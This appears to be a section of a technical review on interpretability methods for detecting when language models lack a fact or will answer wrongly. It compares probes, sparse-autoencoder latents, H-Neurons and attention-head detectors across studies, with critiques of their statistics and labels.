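### Known and forgotten facts about one subject

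A subject's fame cannot explain why a model knows one fact about it and not another. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) designed the dataset in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* around such cases. They took football players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, with four relations for each type, and wrote prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is". For 1,865 of the 3,669 subjects, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact but not all. A detector that gives one score per subject, as KEEN does, must be wrong about some of the facts for each of these 1,865 subjects.

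They labeled each fact by where the model ranked the tokens of the correct answer among all the tokens in its vocabulary, rather than by grading written answers. A fact was "known" if more of these tokens were in the top 500 than in the bottom 30%, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true. These labels are looser than correctness, because a model that ranks the right token 400th will normally output something else. The labels also leave out facts whose tokens fall between the two bands, which makes the remaining cases easier to separate.

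A probe could also do well on these labels by recognising which relation the prompt asks about. Any model is likely to rank the digits of a release year highly after "was released in", while a director's surname could easily rank near the bottom. Tamoyan and colleagues removed prompt templates and relations that caused obvious problems of this kind, but they report no baseline that uses the relation alone.

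The table gives the results on held-out facts for linear probes trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The baseline is the accuracy of always choosing the more common label.

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 | 0.857 |
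| Pythia 12B | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.265 | 0.903 |

In the four Pythia models, the signal seems to be almabsent at 70 million parameters and about equally strong from 1.4 to 12 billion, where AUROC is practically the same. Tamoyan and colleagues instead report that the signal grows stronger with size, because the gain over the baseline rises. That gain rises mainly because the baseline falls. Larger models forget fewer facts, so the two labels become more balanced and guessing succeeds less often. AUROC is better for comparing the models because it doesn't depend on that balance.

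To see when the signal appears, they probed saved copies of Pythia 1.4B from every 5,000 training steps, up to step 143,000. On the untrained model, the probes did no better than the baseline. As the model trained, accuracy on the facts used to train the probes rose quickly and levelled off early, while accuracy on held-out facts improved more gradually.

Tamoyan and colleagues say that the signal peaks in intermediate layers, but where it peaks depends on the measurement. In the Pythia 1.4B run, middle layers were best on the facts used to train the probes, and upper layers were best on held-out facts, which are the better test. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy levelled off at about the fifth of 26 layers and dipped slightly in the last three. In Pythia 12B, it rose steadily through the network.

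Gemma's early plateau raises some doubt about whether the probe measures successful recall. In Geva and colleagues' account, attention heads retrieve the attribute in the upper layers, so at the fifth layer the last token cannot yet reflect whether retrieval worked. A probe could succeed that early by detecting the relation or how familiar the subject was.

### Probes in several languages

A probe trained on English questions could depend on English wording. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, tested this with questions in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. Half of the questions contained a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" Each of these had a counterpart with a true premise, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"

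Xiao and colleagues call these questions unknown and known, but the labels refer to whether a question can be answered. For example, nobody can say when Google released ChatGPT, because Google didn't release it. The model needs some knowledge to notice the false premise, so the task is somewhat related to the knowledge boundary, but success doesn't show that a probe could predict the model's own errors.

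Researchers trained a linear probe for every layer and language on the last token of the question, then tested it on the other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19 of 28. In Llama models, transfer peaked in the middle layers. Khmer was the hardest language to transfer to. Even at layer 19, the accuracy of a probe trained on English fell from 89% to 79% on Khmer questions. Probes trained on Khmer lost much less accuracy on other languages.

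Xiao and colleagues then tried two corrections that need no retraining. Mean shifting moves every hidden state in the new language by the same vector $\Delta$, the difference between the two languages' averages. It greatly improved transfer, which they take to mean that the languages differ largely in their averages. For a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$, however,

$$w\cdot(x+\Delta)+b = w\cdot x + (b + w\cdot\Delta)$$

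Mean shifting adds the same amount to every score, which is the same as moving the threshold. It leaves the ranking of the questions unchanged, so AUROC would not have changed. The part of the loss that it repairs therefore came from a wrong threshold, since the English direction already ranked those questions well enough.

For the other correction, linear projection, Xiao and colleagues used translated pairs of questions to fit a matrix $M$ that maps hidden states in the new language as closely as possible onto those in the probe's language. With this correction, the probes were almost as accurate as in their own languages. Applying $M$ and then the probe is the same as using the direction $Mw$ on the original hidden states. The languages therefore do not share exactly one direction, but the researchers could compute each language's direction from translations, without labelling any questions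 in that language.

Khmer probes did better on the other languages projected into the Khmer space than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projection removes details of English or Chinese that are irrelevant to the task. In support, they report that the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the English hidden states fell from 116 to 87 after projection.

### Sparse autoencoders

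The directions described so far come from labelled examples, so each one depends on the labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, or dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. In simplified notation,

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

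where $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $a_j(x)$ is how active it is on the hidden state $x$, and $b$ is a constant vector. To compute $a_j$, the SAE multiplies $x$ by a second vector, $e_j$, and adds a constant. If the result is below the latent's threshold, the activation is zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,(\text{number of active latents})$$

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many latents. Suppose that a hidden state is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reconstruct the state exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or as 5 times the third, with a penalty of $\lambda$, so training favours the single latent. If (0.6, 0.8) often occurs alone in the model's hidden states, training puts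 it in the dictionary.

Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognisable property of the text, but they have to check this by looking at what activates each one.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for latents that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They used public SAEs for every layer of the base models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and tested the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two of its Wikidata attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

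For each latent, they measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The separation score for unknown names is the difference,

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of names on which latent $j$ is active. A latent that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.85. The score for known names is the same difference with the sign reversed.

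With so many latents to choose from, some will separate names of only one type, by responding to a detail specific to that type. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types. A latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would rank below one that scored 0.6 on all four. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

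The best latents worked for all four types. The one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the films and songs "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while the one for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The researchers also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown names were active on these more often, and the latents for known names less often. The search also succeeded in Llama 3.1 8B.

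This is good evidence for a general signal of familiarity, and changing the activity of these latents also changes whether the chat model declines to answer. But the labels apply to names, so the latents, like KEEN, can't distinguish known from unknown facts about the same subject.

Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search with labels closer to the knowledge boundary. They took the chat version of Gemma 2B, excluded questions it declined to answer, and looked for latents whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. They read the hidden state just before the reply, at the token that names the model as the next speaker. The best latent predicted errors moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. It is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, so it seems to represent the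 general idea that something is unknown.

Tamoyan and colleagues applied the separation-score method to Gemma 2 2B, using their own labels. Latents for known facts separated best around layers 6 to 14. Scores for forgotten facts were lower and more variable, so no SAE latent marked a missing fact as clearly as one marks an unfamiliar name.

### Which layers carry the signal

The studies disagree about the best layer, but they use different labels and read different tokens.

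| Study | What the signal separates | Token | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Known and unknown names | End of the name | Rises to about layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, then level |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Real and invented names | End of the name | Just before the middle |
| Xiao and colleagues | True and false premises | End of the question | Middle in Llama, layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B |
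| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Right and wrong answers | End of the question | Level from about the middle, with the best layer 44% to 95% of the way up |

Signals about names appear in earlier layers than signals about whole questions. This fits the recall account, in which early layers gather facts about the subject and later layers select the one that answers the question. But the studies differ in so many ways that the pattern is only suggestive. Testing it would require applying both kinds of label to the same model and questions.

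The best layers that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found differ less in performance than their positions suggest. Prediction improves little after the network's midpoint, so small differences in score can decide which layer ranks first. Layer 76 of Llama 3.3 70B was best on TriviaQA, but layer 32, chosen separately for the sums, did better on them, with an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.84.

The fact that a probe can read the signal at many layers is also weaker evidence for the distributed view than it seems. If one neuron in layer 9 wrote the whole signal, the signal would stay in the residual stream, and a probe could still read it at layers 10, 15 and 20 unless later components cancelled it. A plateau in probe performance is therefore compatible with a single source. A steady rise, as in Pythia 12B, fits better with contributions from many layers, though later layers could also be converting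 existing information into a form that a linear probe can read.

### One feature, many possible writers

The latent for unknown names is localised in that it is a single entry in the SAE's dictionary, but it may also be distributed, because any number of neurons and heads can write to it. The two descriptions use different bases, or sets of directions for splitting up the hidden state. In the small example above, the same hidden state had two nonzero coordinates in the original basis and one active latent in the SAE's.

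Any signal that a linear probe can read is localised to a single coordinate in some basis, because one can rotate the axes until one of them points along the probe's direction. Localisation is therefore evidence about the model only if the researcher fixed the basis without using the labels. Neurons meet this condition because the model's architecture determines them. SAE latents also meet it, since training an SAE needs no labels, although researchers use labels afterwards to choose among the latents.

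The SAE's basis is only one possible basis, however, and it depends on the training text, the dictionary size and the penalty $\lambda$. Tamoyan and colleagues note that the size of an SAE strongly affects how broad its latents are. A larger dictionary might split the latent for unknown names into one for people and another for films, and the signal would then be two features instead of one.

Counting latents also doesn't show how many neurons contribute to the signal. The input to a latent is $e_j \cdot x$ plus a constant, so it splits into one term per neuron and head, as a linear probe's score does. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 10 and unknown names raise its input from 0 to 12. If one neuron supplied all 12, silencing it would switch the latent off. If 2,000 neurons supplied 0.006 each, silencing one would lower the input only to 11.994, and the latent would stay on.

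The dispute between the localised and distributed views is about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and none of these studies measured it. Tamoyan and colleagues list the components that build the signal among the things they do not know. Ferrando and colleagues did remove the unknown-name direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, replacing each output matrix $W$ with

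$$W - W d^{\top} d$$

where $d$ is the direction, written as a row vector of length 1. After this change, no component can write along $d$. But they changed every matrix because any of them could have been writing to the direction, and this doesn't reveal how many were. Changing one layer's matrix at a time and recording how far the latent's activation fell would give a first estimate.

The same approach could connect this work with H-Neurons. The two lines of research have found the same signal if the output vectors of H-Neurons align with the correctness direction much more than those of other neurons, and if H-Neurons supply most of the gap between right and wrong answers. If they supply only a few percent of the gap, the direction has many other sources.

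## Whether the same neurons and heads are found again

The search for H-Neurons produces a short list of neurons whose activity predicts errors. Calling the signal localised also implies that these neurons carry it and most others don't. One way to test this claim is to repeat the search on a new sample of questions, on another dataset or with another penalty. Most of the same neurons should be found each time if only a few carry the signal. If many similar neurons carry it, each search may return a different selection, and all of them may predict errors about equally well.

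### Correlated neurons and the L1 penalty

An L1 penalty gives no basis for choosing between two neurons that always fire together. Neurons are rarely identical, but near matches cause almost the same problem.

Suppose that neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.98 with each other. In one sample of questions, A's correlation with errors is 0.50 and B's is 0.49. To keep the arithmetic simple, take a linear probe fitted by least squares, with every variable rescaled to a variance of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1. With A alone, the probe's weight is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The probe adds B only if B's covariance with the errors that A leaves unexplained is larger than the penalty. That covariance is

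$$0.49 - 0.98 \times 0.40 = 0.098$$

which is just below 0.1, so B's weight is exactly zero. In another sample, B might have the 0.50 and A the 0.49, and the probe would then keep B and drop A. With 500 questions, the difference between the two correlations has a standard error of about 0.008, so chance alone could easily reverse their order. An L2 penalty with the same setting would keep both neurons, with weights of 0.28 and 0.20.

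The probe's accuracy does not show this, because a probe that uses only A and one that uses only B produce scores with a correlation of 0.98, so they detect errors about equally well.

The choice is less arbitrary when A and B are less correlated. With a correlation of 0.7 instead of 0.98, the probe would leave B out only if B's correlation with errors were below 0.38. It would therefore keep B if B predicted errors as well as A does.

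The elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, makes a probe keep similar neurons together, but the list of neurons is no longer short. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same trade-off in SAEs, where strongly correlated activations also make L1 penalties unstable. About 22 latents were active at a time with an L1 penalty, compared with more than 200 with the elastic net.

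### Jaccard similarity

Researchers usually measure how far two lists agree by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(S,T) = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

If two searches each return ten neurons and seven are the same, there are 13 different neurons in all, so the Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or 0.54, even though the lists have 70% of their neurons in common. For lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.45 means that they share 62% of their neurons, and 0.69 means 82%. Almost no agreement is expected by chance, since two random lists of ten from the 348,160 feed-forward neurons in Gemma 3 4B would share a neuron about once in 3,500 attempts.

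### Repeating the search for H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used the same general method as Gao and colleagues, but with one fixed penalty strength, and they counted every neuron with a positive or negative weight. Their lists contain two to nine neurons, compared with about 35 in the original study of Gemma 3 4B. They also counted refusals, which Gao and colleagues had excluded, as wrong answers, so their lists could include neurons that merely register a refusal.

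The detection result replicates. In Gemma 3 4B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and MedGemma's scores were somewhat lower on all three.

Cavus and colleagues also claim larger gaps over the baseline than in the original study on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but their comparison doesn't support this. They subtract 0.5 from their AUROC scores, which gives 0.311 and 0.474, and set the results against 0.149 and 0.150 from the original. Those two figures are differences in accuracy between H-Neurons and randomly chosen neurons, which themselves do better than chance. (Cavus and colleagues attribute them to a different model family, but they match the original results for Gemma 3 4B.)

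A fairer comparison uses the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers) of the replication's probe trained on TriviaQA, the dataset Gao and colleagues also trained on. This probe scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, 6 points below the original score, and 65.3% on NQ-Open, 5 points below. On BioASQ it scored 78.1%, 7 points above the original. The comparison is still rough because the two studies graded answers differently.

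Cavus and colleagues then checked the lists by looking for strong correlations between listed and unlisted neurons. They also refitted the L1 probe five times on bootstrap samples, which are training sets drawn at random with replacement from the original examples. Finally, they fitted an L2 probe and counted how many of the listed neurons were among its top-ranked ones. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

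| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons on the list | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Listed neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unlisted one | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average Jaccard similarity between bootstrap lists | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Listed neurons that the L2 probe also ranks at the top | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 22 listed neurons, 19 have a strongly correlated partner outside the list. For each listed neuron, the highest such correlation lies between 0.613 and 0.973, so some have a nearly identical partner, as in the example, while others have only a loosely similar one. A neuron with a correlation of 0.7 to an H-Neuron shares about half its variance with it, and may not predict errors at all. A more direct test for substitutes would be to remove the listed neurons, fit a new probe to the rest and measure how much accuracy falls.

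The small overlap with the L2 probe arises partly because an L2 penalty divides weight among similar neurons. If 50 nearly identical neurons each have a correlation of 0.5 with errors and one unrelated neuron has a correlation of 0.2, a penalty of the same strength as before gives each of the 50 a weight of about 0.01 and the unrelated neuron a weight of 0.18. The unrelated neuron ranks first, although the group predicts errors much better. The small overlap therefore fits the idea that H-Neurons belong to groups of similar neurons, but it doesn't make the neurons the L2 probe ranks highest better candidates for study.

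The most direct evidence is a bootstrap test on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, where redrawing the training examples replaced more than a third of a typical list of neurons. Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons are good detectors but not the only place the signal is found. They describe their cut-offs, such as 0.7 for a stable list, as rules of thumb.

However, correlated neurons alone do not establish the distributed view, because many interchangeable neurons in later layers may all be responding to a single earlier component.

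### Lists from different datasets

The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 0.29. The lists for TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one (0.08), and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open share none, so no neuron is on all three lists.

The TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons, far more than random selection would give (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷). Two searches on the same dataset reach an agreement of only 0.45 to 0.69 out of 1.0, so some of the disagreement between the two lists must come from the instability of the search itself. The rest may reflect a difference between general and medical questions.

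A few neurons recur. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Neuron 3593 in layer 26 is on Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and NQ-Open and on MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Neuron numbers can be compared between these two models because they are versions of one another, whereas neuron 4146 in a Llama model would be unrelated. These two neurons are the best candidates for a localised part of the signal, but Cavus and colleagues did not test either alone.

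They also tested each probe on the other datasets. The table gives the AUROC in Gemma 3 4B.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

Every probe does better than chance on every dataset. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists have no neuron in common, but the NQ-Open probe scores 0.809 on BioASQ, and the BioASQ probe scores 0.646 on NQ-Open. Two entirely different lists can therefore carry related information about errors, and either list is unlikely to be the only place to find it.

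The BioASQ probe is nearly perfect on its own dataset but the worst of the three on the others, so it may have learned something peculiar to BioASQ. The grading method may explain this, because it searches each response for the reference answer. If some biomedical questions have long reference answers that no response would match word for word, the model would always be marked wrong on them, and a probe could succeed by recognising that type of question. Small differences in the table mean little, since the NQ-Open probe scored 0.628 on its own dataset in one run and 0.702 in another.

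### Transfer between six kinds of task

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, reached a more negative conclusion. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained an L1 probe on each of six domains and tested each probe on all six. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models, first for the probe trained on the test domain and then for the probes trained on the other five.

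| Domain | What the model has to do | Own probe | Other probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question in its own words | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Choose a court's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Label a sentence with one of three sentiments | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | Choose an answer from four options | 0.802 | 0.590 |
| Morality | Give one of two verdicts on an action | 0.846 | 0.574 |
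| Code | Decide whether code has a vulnerability | 0.585 | 0.515 |

The overall average is 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Across the models, the gap ranges from 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

However, the domains differ in format as well as subject. Only the trivia questions ask the model to state a fact from memory in its own words. A wrong sentiment label is a mistake, but it doesn't mean that the model lacks a fact. Transfer is best between law and science, with an average AUROC of 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both require structured logical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these are the only two tasks in which the model picks from a list of four or five options.

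Format could also explain why some probes do worse than chance on a new domain. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as a sign that the same neurons predict errors in one domain and correct answers in the other. But suppose a model answers "yes" half the time on both tasks. On code, 70% of its "yes" answers and 30% of its "no" answers are wrong, and on moral judgements these percentages are reversed. A neuron that responds only to the word "yes" would then have an AUROC of 0.70 on code and 0.30 on moral judgements, even though it carries no information about what the model knows.

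Neurons respond to the format of a question, so a change of format could change which neurons predict errors. Vaddi and Vaddi are therefore wrong to conclude that, because they looked at neurons, the differences must lie in the model's computation and not just in the way they tested it.

Their neuron score also differs from the original CETT because they multiply a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector but don't divide by the length of the layer's whole output. In the earlier two-neuron example, A would score 3 instead of 3/5. If a layer produces larger outputs on long legal passages than on short trivia questions, neurons will tend to score higher on the legal passages, which could make it harder for a probe to transfer. Some test sets are also very small. Llama-3.1-8B had only 26 moral questions, and the 95% confidence interval for its own probe on them ran from 0.54 to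 0.94.

Finally, Vaddi and Vaddi infer from the probes' failure to transfer that the neurons differ between domains, but they did not compare the lists of neurons. The results for BioASQ and NQ-Open show that probes can transfer without sharing any neurons. Two probes could also use the same neurons but fail to transfer because they weight them differently.

Within each domain, refitting a probe with five different random seeds gave lists of neurons with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467, ranging from 0.351 to 0.640. The paper describes this as moderate agreement and as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. At that level of similarity, about a third of a typical list changes with the seed. An L1 logistic regression normally has a single best solution for a given training set, so the variation must come from a different split of the data or from a fitting procedure that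 stopped early, neither of which is related to hallucination.

The number of neurons selected also depends on the prompt. When Vaddi and Vaddi told Phi-3.5-mini to think step by step, the number selected on the trivia questions rose from 71 to 171.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of transfer. Cavus and colleagues moved probes between datasets of short factual questions and found that they kept some of their accuracy, while Vaddi and Vaddi's probes lost most of theirs when moved between tasks with different formats and kinds of error. Together, the results suggest that H-Neuron probes detect something shared by failures of factual recall but not by mistakes in general. Researchers could separate the effects of subject and format by testing probes on legal, financial and scientific facts in the same short-answer format, and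 then on the same trivia questions in several formats.

Orgad and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues both found that signals read from a whole layer can transfer poorly, just as short lists of neurons can. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by comparing probes on the hidden state, using the angle between L2 probes and the overlap between the coordinates that L1 probes select. Poor transfer therefore favours neither the localised nor the distributed view.

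### How consistently RAUQ selects heads

The best evidence on attention heads comes from RAUQ, which chooses the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token. It chooses again for every answer, so Vazhentsev and colleagues could count how often each head was chosen. They did this for Llama-3.1 8B on two very different tasks, translating from German (WMT14) and answering conversational questions about a passage (CoQA).

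RAUQ most often chose the same head on both tasks in 11 of the 13 layers it uses. That gives a Jaccard similarity of 11/15, or 0.73, which is higher than for any pair of H-Neuron lists from different datasets. If RAUQ chose one of the 32 heads in each layer at random, its choices for the two tasks would match in fewer than one layer on average. In each of layers 12 and 13, it chose the same head for every answer on both tasks.

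The choice of head is less consistent in other layers. In layer 14, the most frequent head on CoQA came first for only 27% of answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues say that the most frequent head usually accounts for more than 90% of cases, which is true of eight of the 13 layers on translation but only five on CoQA.

The selection rule ignores whether an answer is correct, so this consistency does not show that the same heads always carry the signal. A head that usually attends to the preceding token will rank first on almost any text, even if that attention has nothing to do with errors.

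Whether the same predictive heads recur could be checked by comparing the heads that Vazhentsev and colleagues picked for different tasks when they used a small validation set instead of the rule.

### The earlier dispute over knowledge neurons

Researchers had a similar dispute about knowledge neurons. In 2022, Dai and colleagues, who introduced the term, claimed that a model stores each fact in a handful of these neurons. They scored each neuron by how strongly it affected the probability of the right answer. When they silenced the highest-scoring neurons, that probability fell.

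Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They used sentences that require "this" or "that" before a singular noun, or "these" or "those" before a plural one. In BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. They repeated the search for many pairs of determiner and noun, using 1,000 sentences per pair. The plural neuron appeared in every search with "these" or "those". The singular neuron appeared in 93% of searches with "this" and 75% of searches with "that".

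These neurons are much more repeatable than H-Neurons, but they don't control the choice of word, since silencing them changed which word the model preferred in at most 5.2% of cases. The plural neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly either. Silencing it also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons capture which words tend to occur together, and that the idea of knowledge neurons is "at best, an oversimplification".

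Their search also shares a weakness with the L1 probe. They adjusted the cut-off until two to five neurons remained, so the method guaranteed a short list for both grammar and facts.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) challenges the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of neurons. It reports that exceptions are widespread and proposes that the neurons involved depend on the query. Using this idea to erase facts from Llama 3 8B worked 8% and 9% better than two baseline methods. If a fact's neurons can change with the query, it is less surprising that the neurons that predict errors change with the dataset.

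Niu and colleagues' use of grammar as a control would also be worth trying on H-Neurons. A researcher could train the same L1 probe to predict a model's grammatical mistakes. If that probe were as accurate with as few neurons, its success with so few neurons on missing facts would not be evidence of a mechanism specific to them.

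## How well a few components predict errors compared with the whole hidden state

A search for H-Neurons may return a different list each time, but a short list could still predict errors as well as the whole hidden state does. That would support the localised view, because the rest of the hidden state would add little to the prediction. If a probe on the whole hidden state predicted errors much better, the list would be missing much of the signal.

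### What a fair comparison needs

A detector that uses a few components and one that uses the whole hidden state should share the same model, questions, correctness labels, training examples and tokens. Any of these can affect the results more than the choice of component. In Orgad and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, for instance, moving a probe from the last token of the reply to the exact answer raised AUROC by 0.14.

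For a fair comparison, the hidden-state probe should use its best layer, chosen on questions outside the test set. A list of neurons or heads can draw on every layer, so comparing it with a probe on one badly chosen layer favours the list. The researcher should use the same kind of classifier for both and tune them with equal effort. If one detector also uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the comparison needs a baseline that uses those probabilities alone.

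The whole hidden state may not predict errors better than a few components, even in a fair comparison. Attention weights and CETT values are not terms in the sum that a linear probe takes as input, so they may carry information that the probe misses.

### Head Entropy against hidden states

Ostmeier and colleagues compared Head Entropy, their probe on attention entropies, with several other detectors on the same questions and labels. The table gives the average AUROC for each model, with Head Entropy first in each pair. For the new datasets, they trained on one dataset and tested on the other two.

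| Model | Same dataset, against lookback ratios | New datasets, against lookback ratios | Question only, against hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.61 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.64 |

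On the same dataset, Head Entropy beats the other trained probes, including one on hidden states, by only about 0.02 on average. The choice of dataset matters much more. For Llama 3.1 8B, Head Entropy scores 0.94 on TriviaQA but 0.74 on the medical questions of MedMCQA. For Qwen3 8B, it scores 0.95 on MedMCQA when each head's entropy is averaged over the tokens, but 0.87 with the maximum and 0.73 with the minimum, although the paper describes the three methods as within 2 points of each other.

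On new datasets, Head Entropy averages 0.76 and lookback ratios 0.70. Both measure attention, so this result doesn't show whether attention transfers better than hidden states do.

The direct comparison with hidden states is largest when both probes use only the question. Head Entropy leads by 0.79 to 0.68 on TriviaQA, 0.79 to 0.62 on MedMCQA and 0.60 to 0.56 on HotpotQA. (Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that the signal in the question grows with model size, but they report no HotpotQA accuracy for Qwen3 32B, so its high average probably leaves out the hardest dataset.)

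However, the hidden-state probe reads only the final layer, while Head Entropy uses heads from every layer. Other researchers have usually found the signal strongest in the middle layers or somewhat later. For example, the direction found by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reached 0.80 on TriviaQA at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts and grading differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a probe on a better layer could plausibly match Head Entropy on TriviaQA.

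### The prediction rejection ratio

Vazhentsev and colleagues mainly report a different measure for RAUQ, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It shows how much a detector would help if a system withheld the most doubtful answers. Starting from a full set of answers, one rejects the most uncertain answer, then the next, and records the average quality of the remaining answers at each step. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve,

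$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{detector}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where the ideal order rejects the worst answers first. A PRR of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Vazhentsev and colleagues stop after rejecting half of the answers, because rejecting more is seldom practical.

Suppose a model gives two right and two wrong answers, and a detector ranks a wrong answer as the most uncertain and a right answer second. Accuracy on the remaining answers starts at 0.50, rises to 0.67 after one rejection and returns to 0.50 after two. The ideal order, which rejects both wrong answers first, gives 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00, while random rejection gives 0.50 on average at each point. Averaged over the three points, the detector is 0.056 above random and the ideal order is 0.222 above it, so the PRR is 0.056 / 0.222 = 0.25.

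The order of the two remaining answers doesn't affect the PRR, but it changes the AUROC, which is 0.75 if the detector gives the wrong answer the higher uncertainty and 0.50 if it gives the right answer the higher uncertainty. A PRR therefore can't be converted into an AUROC. Unlike the AUROC, the PRR also works with graded quality, such as a translation score.

### RAUQ against token probabilities

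The natural baselines for RAUQ are perplexity, which averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the probability of the whole answer. The table gives the PRR for four base models, first averaged over 12 question-answering, summarization and translation datasets, then on TriviaQA alone.

| Model | Datasets | RAUQ | Perplexity | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | All 12 | 0.413 | 0.370 | 0.342 |
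| | TriviaQA | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.527 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | All 12 | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.291 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.608 | 0.601 | 0.610 |
| Gemma-2 9B | All 12 | 0.422 | 0.385 | 0.357 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.633 | 0.660 | 0.649 |
| Falcon-3 10B | All 12 | 0.351 | 0.326 | 0.301 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.674 |

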